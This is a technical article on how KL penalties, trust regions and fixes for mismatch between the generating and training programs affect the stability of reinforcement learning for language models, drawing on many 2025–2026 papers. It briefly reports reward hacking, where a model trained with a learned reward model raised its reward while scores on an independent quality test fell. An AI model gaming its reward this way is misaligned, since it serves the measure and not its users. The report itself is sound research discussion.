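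In this ideal case, the policy keeps the relative probabilities of the correct responses, just as it would with a frozen reference. Real training uses only a few samples per prompt and introduces errors. Throughout training, a penalty on distance from a frozen reference counteracts errors from early rounds. A new snapshot already contains those errors, so penalizing distance from it helps preserve them.

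Kaddour's method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO), applies the same formula to a sampled group. Let p_i be the i-th response's share of the group's total probability under the current policy, and p_i^old its share under the rollout policy. The target share is

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{\mathrm{old}}\,e^{A_i}}{\sum_j p_j^{\mathrm{old}}\,e^{A_j}},$$

and training minimizes −Σ q_i ln p_i. The gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is p_i − q_i, which becomes zero when the policy matches the target. If two of eight equally probable responses are correct, their combined target share is 77%, up from 25%. Any further passes over the batch aim at the same 77%.

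Kaddour compared TPO with GRPO on a hard task in which small transformers, trained from scratch, had to output seven to ten tokens in the right order. They were rewarded only if the whole sequence was correct. Because there was no competent starting model to stay near, GRPO's KL term measured distance from the rollout policy, with β = 0.04. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake, for the same number of prompts.

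| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| GRPO with the KL term | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without it | 66.6% | 92.5% | over 95% | over 95% |
| PPO | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | over 95% |

GRPO without the KL term failed even though it still had clipping. Kaddour concludes that the KL term is GRPO's main stabilizer when rewards are rare. PPO, which Kaddour lists as having clipping as its only safeguard, did slightly better than the stabilized GRPO on the seven- and eight-token versions of the task, so clipping alone can be enough on these easier versions.

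This is weak evidence about large language models, which start with considerable ability and train at far lower learning rates than the 0.001 used here. Kaddour's language-model experiments compare TPO with GRPO, but they don't compare GRPO with and without the KL term. The result also doesn't support a penalty towards the starting model, which here was a randomly initialized network.

Using a snapshot as the KL reference changes the effect of groups with uniform outcomes. When Kaddour removed these groups from GRPO's loss, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. The likely reason is that the mixed groups move the policy on the first pass over a batch, and on later passes the KL term in the uniform groups pulls it back towards the snapshot. This pull can undo only the current round's changes, whereas a pull towards a distant, frozen reference can undo what the policy has learned over many rounds.

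### A trust region measured in probability

Qi and colleagues propose a different replacement for ratio clipping. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps a trust region, meaning a neighbourhood of the rollout policy in which responses from that policy are still a good guide to improvement. It measures the change at each token as an absolute difference in probability,

$$D_t=\big|\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\big|,$$

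and multiplies the token's contribution to the objective by

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \text{ and } D_t>\delta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first condition holds when the update would move the token farther from the rollout policy. Updates that move it back toward that policy always count. The threshold δ was 0.15 or 0.2 in most of the experiments. In the earlier example, the token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 can keep rising, but the one that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 has crossed a threshold of 0.15. A second variant uses a KL divergence computed over two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, with a threshold of 0.05.

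On the 1,460 solvable problems, DPPO trained stably and reached nearly perfect accuracy. Its stability depended on measuring change from the probabilities the generating program had used. When the team instead used probabilities recalculated by the training program, as many open implementations do, training collapsed.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep an unrestricted method from collapsing. Blocking updates on tokens from incorrect responses whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. These harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of all updates. The team suspects that strongly punishing tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages what it has already learned. This suggests that collapse has a narrow cause, which a developer can address without holding the whole policy near its starting point.

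In the five larger experiments, which used Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on AIME 2024 and 2025 than GRPO with widened clipping. GRPO collapsed in one of the five. *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), from the open training framework verl, includes commands for comparing both DPPO variants with GRPO.

Qi and colleagues also derive a guarantee for this kind of restraint. If a response has T tokens, ξ is the largest possible reward and D_max is the largest total variation distance at any position (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens), the true improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus

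$$2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

For 8,000 tokens and a reward of at most 1, this error term equals 1 when D_max is 0.00009. With changes of 0.15, it is in the millions, so the formula provides no useful guarantee and the case for DPPO depends on the experiments.

DPPO also lets the policy move faster over many rounds than clipping does. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.15 each round reaches 1 in seven rounds, compared with 26 under a ratio limit of 1.2. Because DPPO prevents large shifts within a round but gives rare tokens more room to change, it can train more stably while the policy moves away from its starting model more quickly.

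Yao and colleagues object that DPPO, like clipping, gives no pull back once a token has crossed the threshold. Their alternative, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies the token's gradient by a weight that changes gradually:

$$w_t=1-\operatorname{sign}\big(A_t(\rho_t-1)\big)\,\frac{D_t}{\delta}.$$

As a token moves away, its weight falls to zero at the threshold and becomes negative beyond it, which reverses the update. Across six set-ups, DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method, and it outperformed a plain KL penalty towards the rollout policy in all six. Runs with no trust region did well in some set-ups, but their performance dropped during training in three. With Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17.

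However, the reported threshold casts doubt on this explanation. Yao and colleagues set δ to 12.5, but no probability can change by more than 1. If this is the δ in the formula, the weight stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and the update never reverses. Something other than tokens being pulled back across a threshold would then have to explain the good results.

### Unstable updates, slow drift and flawed rewards

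A limit on how far the policy can move from the rollout policy may well prevent sudden collapse better than the reference penalty does. It restricts the updates that cause collapse while still letting the policy learn over many rounds. Baronio and colleagues found that a reference penalty slowed learning without making training more stable, which is consistent with this.

A penalty measured from each round's snapshot can't distinguish a policy that wanders near its starting point from one that steadily drifts away. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Suppose each round takes the policy 0.00001 nats per token away from its snapshot. After 100 rounds in the same direction, the policy is 100 times as far from its starting point as after one round, so the divergence is 10,000 times as large, or 0.1 nats per token. If the rounds go in random directions,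 the divergence is only about 0.001 nats per token. The penalty has the same tiny value in every round in both cases.

When a program checks the answers and gives a reward of 1 or 0, a problem stops changing the policy once the policy solves it every time, which reduces this drift. The drift can still be harmful, because other problems continue to change the shared parameters and nothing in the objective protects abilities that the training problems don't test.

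A limit on step size can't correct a flawed reward either, because it only slows the policy's optimization of that reward. Qi and colleagues saw this when they used DPPO with a learned reward model to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on general instructions. The reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the model's scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of response quality, fell over the same period, even though the trust region was active throughout. The team interpreted this as reward hacking. They reported the model from step 150, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, compared with 59.4% before training.

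## Training runs that collapsed without the penalty

Some models stopped learning when their developers removed the KL penalty. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), at Ant Group and Renmin University of China, report the largest example in *Ring-Zero*. They used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics to a base model with a trillion parameters, without any human-written solutions, and kept a KL penalty during the first stage of training. To test whether the penalty mattered, they trained a smaller model from the same family with and without it. The large and small models are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller one uses 7.4 billion of its 104 billion.

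In Tang and colleagues' experiments, one program generated the responses and another computed the updates. Without the penalty, the two programs' log-probabilities for the same tokens moved further apart, entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. The gap stayed small when the penalty was included, and the policy kept exploring while the reward rose steadily. Tang and colleagues plot these results but give no numbers in the text. They lacked the computing power to run such tests on the trillion-parameter model, so it is unclear whether that model would have collapsed too.

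The team used a very weak k3 penalty in the loss, with β = 0.0001 (1/400 of DeepSeek's original value), and regularly replaced the reference model with a newer checkpoint.

The rest of the recipe helps explain why so weak a penalty mattered. A base model rarely writes out its reasoning, so the team wanted useful but rare tokens to become likely quickly. Instead of ordinary clipping, Tang and colleagues used CISPO, a rule from the Chinese company MiniMax that keeps every token's reward signal and limits only its weight. Each token contributes

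$$\min(\rho_t,\,5)\;A\;\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t}).$$

In a comparison on the 104-billion-parameter model, CISPO learned fastest and was the least stable, followed by DAPO and then GRPO on both counts. Apart from the KL penalty, the recipe had little to stop a token's probability from moving too far in one round.

### Why the penalty was only temporary

In the first stage, the loss was summed over all tokens without dividing by response length, which favoured long responses. The team also raised the length limit in steps from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Responses became long and repetitive, and the disagreement between the two programs grew until it threatened to end training.

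Tang and colleagues then sampled several solutions to each question from the trained model, chose the shortest correct one, and had the model cut any passages it classified as redundant. They fine-tuned the original base model on these shortened solutions, a step they call self-distillation. The new model had learned to reason without thousands of reinforcement-learning updates, and the gap between the programs was much smaller.

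The team removed the penalty for the next stage because the distilled model was already a strong starting point, and a penalty would have restricted its exploration unnecessarily. The trillion-parameter model's score on the 2026 AIME problems rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the stage without a penalty. But the team had also begun to divide the loss by response length, which stopped responses from growing without limit. That change and the smaller gap may have contributed as much to the stability of this stage as the better starting model did.

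### How small disagreements compound

The generating and training programs disagree partly because they do the arithmetic in a different order and round differently. The generating program may also have older parameters. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two causes. Let q be the probability with which the generating program chose a token. Let π_old be the probability that the training program computes with the same parameters. Then

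$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

Numerical discrepancies between the generating program and the training program are usually tiny, but a few are large. In a Qwen3-8B example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's most likely continuation was a colon and a line break. In a run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest in a batch could approach 1, so one program gave the token nearly 2.7 times the probability the other did.

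Both causes make the data off-policy, meaning that the responses come from a different distribution from the one that training updates. Suppose the generating program chooses token A 80% of the time and token B 20%, while the training program gives them 81% and 19%. Suppose also that the two choices are equally good, so that training should leave their probabilities alone. Raising the log-odds of A raises ln π(A) at a rate of 0.19 and lowers ln π(B) at a rate of 0.81. The average over the training program's own distribution is zero. Over the responses actually sampled, it is

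$$0.80\times0.19-0.20\times0.81=-0.01.$$

If both tokens have a positive advantage, the update lowers the probability of A, back towards 80%. If both have a negative advantage, it raises the probability further above 80%, which widens the gap and makes the next error larger. Li and colleagues show that, in general, the update pulls the policy towards the generating program's distribution where the expected advantage is positive, and pushes it away where that advantage is negative, as it tends to be after a mistake in the working.

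Weighting each token by π_θ/q removes this error. In the example, the weights are 1.0125 for A and 0.95 for B, and the average returns to zero. But when the distributions are further apart, a few very large weights can dominate the average, and capping them brings back part of the error. This problem is worse when weighting whole responses, because the token weights multiply. If each token's log-probability is 0.001 nats higher under π_θ than under q, the weight of an 8,000-token response is e⁸, or about 3,000.

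Li and colleagues measured when the importance weights stop being reliable by training Qwen3-1.7B on responses from a generating program that kept its initial parameters. They tracked the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise average. At step 11, it fell below half the actual number of samples, and the weighted run began to depart from normal training.

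A fixed reference doesn't make the two programs agree or repair the weights, but it does limit how far the accumulated errors can carry the policy. As a simple model, let d be the accumulated drift and e the error that each step adds. Feedback enlarges the drift by a fraction g per step, and the penalty removes a fraction c:

$$d_{n+1}=(1+g-c)\,d_n+e.$$

Suppose each training step adds drift e, feedback increases the existing drift by g = 2% per step, and the penalty removes a fraction c of it. Without the penalty, the drift after 500 steps is about a million times e. With c = 1%, it is about 14,000 times e and still growing, so the penalty only slows the growth. With c = 3%, the drift levels off at about 100 times e. In this model, even a weak penalty limits the drift as long as it is stronger than the feedback.

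k3 in the loss may also help at very low β because it pulls so strongly on tokens that have become much rarer than under the reference. With one update per round, β = 0.0001 cancels an advantage of −0.6 once the reference gives the token about 6,000 times the policy's probability. Such a penalty hardly affects ordinary learning, but it does discourage training from eliminating tokens altogether. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether this is what prevented their collapse.

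### Training on delayed responses

Large training systems often run generation and training at the same time, so that neither has to wait for the other. The model is then trained on responses generated several updates earlier.

Shah and colleagues mostly used fresh responses to test the four KL placements, but they also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown number puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. They used Dr. GRPO with 16 responses per question, a limit of 4,096 tokens and β = 0.005, and trained for up to 350 steps.

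| Setting | Average pull with fresh responses | Training with delayed responses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | Unstable |
| k1 in the loss | None | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Away from the reference | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Towards the reference | Stable |
| k1 in the reward | Towards the reference | Stable |

Training was stable only with the two placements that pull the policy towards the reference, so it is unlikely that the benefit came merely from an extra term in the objective. Using k1 in the loss may even cause instability when there is a delay between generating responses and training on them, because its effects cancel on average only when the responses are fresh. With old responses, it pushes the policy in the wrong direction, away from the older policy that generated them, though the push is small at β = 0.005.

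Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a delay of 10. With fresh responses, lower values of β had given this model higher scores on the same questions. The delayed runs also used different training software, but this is still the clearest evidence that a penalty that lowers scores in one training system can stabilize training in another.

### A collapse on spatial questions

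*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* describes a collapse in a different setting. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO trained Qwen2-VL models, which accept video as well as text, to answer questions such as how many chairs are in a room or how far apart two objects are. They generated more than 100,000 questions from annotated 3D scans of rooms. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones.

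The evidence for the collapse is a plot of the format reward, which a response earns by putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. This reward collapsed during training with β = 0 but not with β = 0.0001. Freezing most of the model evidently didn't prevent the collapse.

The researchers suggest that the nature of spatial questions may be responsible for the collapse. These models also had little reasoning ability to build on. Before training, they scored lower when asked to think step by step than when asked for a short answer. The best models after training used the short-answer prompt, which had no format reward. With a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001), the 2-billion-parameter model rose from 23.3% to 35.4% on the test set and the 7-billion-parameter model from 32.2% to 40.7%. The researchers report no measurements of the gap between generation and training, so this collapse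 may have had another cause.

### What separates these runs from the stable ones

Many runs without a penalty did not collapse, including those of Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO. The table compares the age of the oldest responses used in these runs and in the runs on text. With 16 updates per batch, the last update uses responses generated 15 updates earlier.

| Run without a penalty | Starting model | Age of oldest responses, in updates | Result |
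|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5B to 32B | 0 | Stable |
| Shah and colleagues, fresh responses | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | Stable |
| Yu and colleagues (DAPO) | Qwen2.5-32B base | 15 | 50% on AIME 2024 |
| Shah and colleagues, delayed | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| Tang and colleagues | 104B mixture-of-experts base | 15 or more | Collapse |

Fresh responses help, but the age of the responses alone doesn't explain the results. DAPO trained successfully on responses as old as some of those that caused trouble for Shah and colleagues. However, its generating program received new parameters after every batch, so each batch began with fresh responses. DAPO also limits probability ratios to 1.28, compared with 5 for Tang and colleagues, and switches off the training signal beyond that limit.

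Model size doesn't separate collapsed runs from stable ones either. Runs collapsed at 4 billion and 104 billion parameters, while stable runs ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion. The type of model may matter more. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts. If a rounding difference changes which parts are used, the two programs use different parameters for the same token and can give it very different probabilities. Collapses occurred both in runs that started from base models and in runs that started from models with earlier instruction training.

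### Collapses the penalty did not prevent

A weak KL penalty doesn't guarantee stability, even when the model trains on fresh responses. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a GRPO run on Countdown, with one update per batch and β = 0.001, in which the reward fell to zero around step 900. The researchers believe that a KL penalty limits the average deviation from the reference model but doesn't stop individual responses from causing unusually large changes. Their method, which blocks such updates, trained smoothly without a reference model. They tested only this coefficient on GRPO, but they found that a strong enough KL loss did prevent collapse with a different objective that used neither clipping nor probability ratios.

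In *PrAg-PO* (2026), strengthening the penalty by raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO but led to much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the wording of the prompts. However, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty maintained entropy better than DAPO's changes alone in very long training runs.

### Removing the mismatch instead

If disagreement between the generating and training programs causes the collapse, developers could make the programs agree and do without the reference model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the best evidence for this. The researchers built VeXact, a generating program that matches the training program's probabilities bit for bit by running the same code for each operation and adding numbers in a fixed order. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used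 generating program, keeping everything else the same.

With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and one update per batch, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, these rewards reached 0.753 and 0.534. Using GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, the VeXact run held a training reward of around 0.93, while one vLLM run dropped to about 0.4 and another fell nearly to zero after step 1,665. The result held for three random seeds, so it probably wasn't caused by an unlucky run.

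The GRPO loss as printed contains only the clipped reward term, with no penalty towards a reference model. If the code uses this loss, these models trained stably without a fixed reference once the programs' outputs matched. The researchers didn't run vLLM with a KL penalty, so their results don't show whether a weak penalty would have worked as well.

They also found that monitoring divergence can miss the problem. In the run that ended near zero, estimates of the KL divergence from the recent policy stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. In a separate check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage with vLLM, and none did with VeXact.

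A simpler remedy is to change how the programs store numbers. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit format. BF16 can represent very large and very small numbers but has few digits of precision, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. They report that switching to FP16 almost eliminates the mismatch and makes training more stable across several algorithms and model families. FP16 also avoids the extra pass through the model that some weighting methods need. They estimate that this pass adds about 25% to the computation needed for training, which is similar to the extra arithmetic for a reference model.

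Tang and colleagues used both approaches, computing the most sensitive operations in 32-bit precision and changing the probability ratio to compare the training program's current probability with the one the generating program had used. With the ratio taken from the generating program alone, training collapsed within about 800 steps. Adding a threshold on the ratio delayed the collapse until about step 2,700, and the corrected ratio kept training stable. They conclude that stability depends mainly on using the corrected ratio and the KL penalty together, but they don't specify whether the run without a penalty had the corrected ratio. If it did, the correction wasn't enough by itself.

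Corrections also work better for rounding errors than for old responses. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps in two conditions. The program that generated responses either stored its parameters in a coarse 8-bit format or kept the initial parameters throughout training. The model solved 8.2% of the test problems before training and 46.5% after training without either source of error.

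| Correction | Accuracy with 8-bit generation | Accuracy with old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Weighting tokens by the probability ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Subtracting the average error (centering) | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Weighting and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Centering recovered all the accuracy lost to rounding error, but no correction came close to recovering what was lost when the responses were old. Li and colleagues explain that rounding error stays about the same size, while policy lag grows with each update. They therefore propose giving the generating program new parameters whenever the effective sample size falls below half. On Qwen3-1.7B, this prevented collapses that corrections to individual tokens had failed to prevent.

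The distinction may be less clear in longer runs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch between the programs as partly a result of unstable training. Its method lowers the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer, which stabilized training and reduced the mismatch.

For systems that train on fresh responses, fixing the mismatch is probably the better choice, because it removes a known cause of collapse without pulling the policy back towards an older model. The case is weaker for systems that train on delayed responses, because updating parameters more often reduces the delay but gives up some of the speed gained by running generation and training in parallel. In the delayed runs of Shah and colleagues, a KL coefficient of 0.005 kept training stable without that loss of speed.

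## Keeping a small penalty and moving the reference model

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in its own reasoning models, but weakened it and regularly updated the reference model from which the penalty measures distance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model using only rule-based rewards. The KL coefficient was 0.001, one-fortieth of the value in the first GRPO run, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so it used 26 reference models in turn. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

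A step here means one policy update. Each round of sampling produced 8,192 responses, enough for 16 steps. The reference model stayed fixed for 25 rounds, or 400 steps, while the rollout policy changed every round.

The researchers used the same coefficient and interval in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which began from a model already fine-tuned on thousands of worked conversations. For this stage, they set the clipping range ε to 10. Probability ratios can't be negative, so this removes the lower limit and lets a token become 11 times as probable in one round before clipping applies. They explain that lower values can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones may cause instability. With such loose clipping, the KL penalty was one of the few parts of the loss still limiting how far the model could change.

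He and colleagues used the same coefficient with a frozen reference, and their model almost stopped improving. DeepSeek's moving reference may explain why its run did not stall, but the two projects also differed in model, data and length limits.

### How far the policy can go

Just after an update, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty has no gradient. The pull grows again as the policy moves away. To see what this does over a long run, suppose that the reward moves the policy one unit in the same direction at every step, and that the penalty removes a fraction c of its distance d from the reference:

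$$d_{n+1}=d_n+1-c\,d_n.$$

With a frozen reference, the distance levels off at 1/c. If the reference moves every N steps, the policy instead advances by

$$\frac{1-(1-c)^N}{c}$$

in each period and never has to stop. The table applies this to DeepSeek's 10,400 steps and 400-step interval. The values of c are only illustrative.

| Fraction removed per step | Total distance, frozen reference | Total distance, reference moved every 400 steps | Total distance, no penalty |
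|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 2,550 | 10,400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 8,580 | 10,400 |

In this model, the stronger penalty would hold the policy within 100 units of a frozen reference. When the reference moves, the same penalty only slows the policy to a quarter of its unpenalized speed, and the weaker penalty slows it by less than a fifth.

Moving the reference changes the ideal optimum in the same way as measuring the penalty from each round's snapshot. If every period reached its optimum, 26 periods at β = 0.001 would produce the same policy as training with a frozen reference and β = 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Real training doesn't reach the optimum in each period, but the calculation shows that moving the reference also weakens the penalty.

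Moving the reference model also makes the measured KL divergence harder to interpret. The divergence grows roughly with the square of distance, so a policy that always stays within 0.0001 nats per token of its current reference could end up about 0.07 nats per token from the original model after 26 equal moves in one direction.

Updating the reference model after every round gives a penalty on distance from the rollout policy, while never updating it gives the original penalty. Other update intervals fall between these two designs, both discussed earlier. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to control how fast the policy changes. Its reward favours short reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. A moving reference suits this problem because the harm comes from rapid change,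 but it offers much less protection against an ability that fades slowly.

### ProRL's eight runs

Researchers at NVIDIA tested a moving reference in a much longer sequence of experiments, which became known as ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). In *Scaling Up RL*, they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already write long solutions, and trained it on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO with k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001. They also borrowed dynamic sampling and separate clipping limits from DAPO, and set the limits on the probability ratio to 0.8 and 1.4.

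They sampled 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.2. Temperature divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At 1.2, odds of 90 to 10 between two tokens become about 86 to 14. A temperature of 0.6 gave higher rewards at first, but training soon became unstable and the AIME 2024 score fell.

The project took about 16,000 GPU-hours. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers sometimes did a "hard reset", in which they replaced the reference model with a more recent snapshot of the policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients.

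| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of problem, without instruction following; limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rise, then become unstable and fall |
| 2 | Hard reset, otherwise the same set-up | Scores rise again |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Responses suddenly lengthen because the model repeats answers and fails to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Responses become somewhat shorter; gains level off |
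| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt, two hard resets | Scores and response length rise |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The final model gained about 15 percentage points in mathematics, 14 in programming, 25 in science and 55 on logic puzzles. The puzzle gain overstates how much its reasoning improved, because the starting model had failed even simple arithmetic puzzles by putting its answers in the wrong format, and it learned to correct this during training.

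### What the resets contributed

Run 2 provides the best evidence for the hard reset. When the researchers extended Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. Run 2 added the reset, kept the same settings, and recovered. But the reset cleared the optimizer's state as well as updating the reference model, and clearing that state could restore learning by itself. After a period of poor training, AdamW's average of recent gradients can keep pushing parameters in a harmful direction, while its average of squared gradients can be so large that useful steps become too small. The researchers didn't test the two resets separately, and several later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses.

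They introduced the resets because the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss as training continues. The k3 estimate may explain how this could happen with β as small as 0.0001. If a token has become 10,000 times rarer than under the reference, k3 is about 9,990, and the penalty pulls on that token as strongly as an advantage of 1 would. A few such tokens could cause the sudden spikes in measured divergence that the researchers treated as a warning sign. Either moving the reference or using a different estimator would remove the spikes.

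Their second version changed both. NVIDIA's blog post *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a run of more than 3,000 steps that used k2 and limited the log ratio to between −10 and 10. For the token in the example, k2's pull is roughly a thousandth of k3's. (The printed formula compares the reference with the rollout policy. Neither changes during an update, so the formula would have no gradient. Presumably the code uses the current policy.) The team moved the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence spiked or validation scores stalled, and did not clear the optimizer. Long training therefore doesn't require clearing it, though this version also changed the clipping range, how advantages are calculated and the length penalty.

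NVIDIA describes the new reference as the "current policy" in one place and the "current best checkpoint" in another. The difference matters if scores have already fallen. A penalty towards the best checkpoint pulls the policy back to where it was before the decline, while a penalty towards the current policy helps keep it in its worse state.

Moving the reference did not keep the model improving indefinitely. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from the 3,000-step ProRL model. Mathematics scores plateaued and then declined with 16 responses per prompt, despite the recipe's periodic resets, but kept rising with 512.

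Liu, Lu and colleagues explain this by analyzing which correct tokens an update misses. If the model has a 1% chance of choosing a particular correct token, a group of 16 samples misses it 85% of the time and a group of 512 only 0.6%. When the sampled tokens earn positive rewards overall, the update can take probability away from correct tokens that it didn't sample. Larger groups reduce this loss because they miss fewer correct tokens, while a KL penalty can only counteract it afterwards.

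### Entropy, and whether only base models can do without a penalty

*Scaling Up RL* compares four ways of handling entropy: GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with a small one (β = 0.0001), DAPO's wider clipping, and an entropy bonus that switches on and off to hold a target level. With the first, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The other three each reduced the problem to some degree. The researchers found the entropy bonus flexible but sensitive to its target, and chose to combine the KL penalty with DAPO's clipping.

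These curves show that even a very small coefficient can help keep a policy varied, but not how the final scores would have changed without the penalty over all eight runs. A moving reference also protects entropy less each time it is updated. If entropy falls by 10% before each of five updates, the sixth reference has 59% of the original entropy, and the penalty then pulls the policy towards that lower level.

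NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas their own starting model already wrote coherent reasoning, so staying near it had some value. This is plausible, but other recipes don't follow that pattern. He et al. removed the penalty from larger models in the same DeepSeek-R1-Distill series as NVIDIA's, and Mistral's researchers removed it from a model that had already been post-trained. DeepSeek kept it for a base model. Tang et al. trained a base model with a penalty, then removed it after distillation had made the starting point stronger, the opposite of what NVIDIA's argument would suggest. The quality of the starting model may affect how much the reference is worth preserving, but these cases suggest that the stability of the training system and the age of the reference matter too.

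### Regularized policy gradients

Zhang and colleagues, who identified the missing importance weight in GRPO's penalty, built a family of corrected methods called Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG). They update the reference after a set number of optimizer steps, or when the average divergence per token exceeds a target. Because the reference is the policy from the last iteration, the program can store its probabilities for the sampled responses before training begins and doesn't need to keep a second model in GPU memory. This removes one of the main reasons for setting β to exactly zero.

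They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on DAPO's mathematics problems, with β = 0.0001, and adopted DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty. They report gains of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO, but the gain depends on the response length and the choice of checkpoint. The table shows the lead over DAPO of one RPG variant, which uses reverse KL and limits the importance weights.

| Context length | AIME 2024, final checkpoint | AIME 2025, final checkpoint | AIME 2024, best checkpoint | AIME 2025, best checkpoint |
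|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | −0.4 | 0.0 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | +4.0 | +6.2 | +0.5 | +3.8 |
| 8,000 tokens | +2.7 | +6.0 | +0.4 | +4.7 |

The 6-point gains are on AIME 2025 at the end of training. With 4,000-token and 8,000-token contexts, the leads are smaller when the methods' best checkpoints are compared, partly because DAPO's score had fallen from its peak by the end. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the same RPG variant finished 4.9 points behind DAPO with a 4,000-token context.

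The KL term probably didn't cause these gains. If the reference is the rollout policy and a token's probability has risen by a factor of 1.28, the upper clipping limit, the reverse KL penalty changes the token's advantage by 0.0001 × ln 1.28, or about 0.000025. Advantages are typically tens of thousands of times larger. The gains seem more likely to come from RPG's handling of importance weights and clipping, which also differs from DAPO's.

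In a separate test with a 4,000-token context, Zhang and colleagues found that β = 0.0001 gave better scores and longer responses than 0.001. They also trained a model without updating the reference and write that its performance "recovers", with longer responses and much lower entropy. The test therefore doesn't establish that updating the reference improves accuracy.

### Lowering the coefficient instead

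A developer could leave the reference model frozen and gradually reduce β. If the penalty coefficient is β/i in the i-th period, the ideal policy is the same as it would be after i periods of resetting the reference with β held constant. Any difference between the two approaches must therefore come from the path that training takes.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that resetting the reference model leads the policy towards flatter regions, where small changes to a response should be less likely to cause large changes in its score. The learned reward model was also more accurate in these regions. These results come from a summarization task, so they may not carry over to long reasoning with a verifier.

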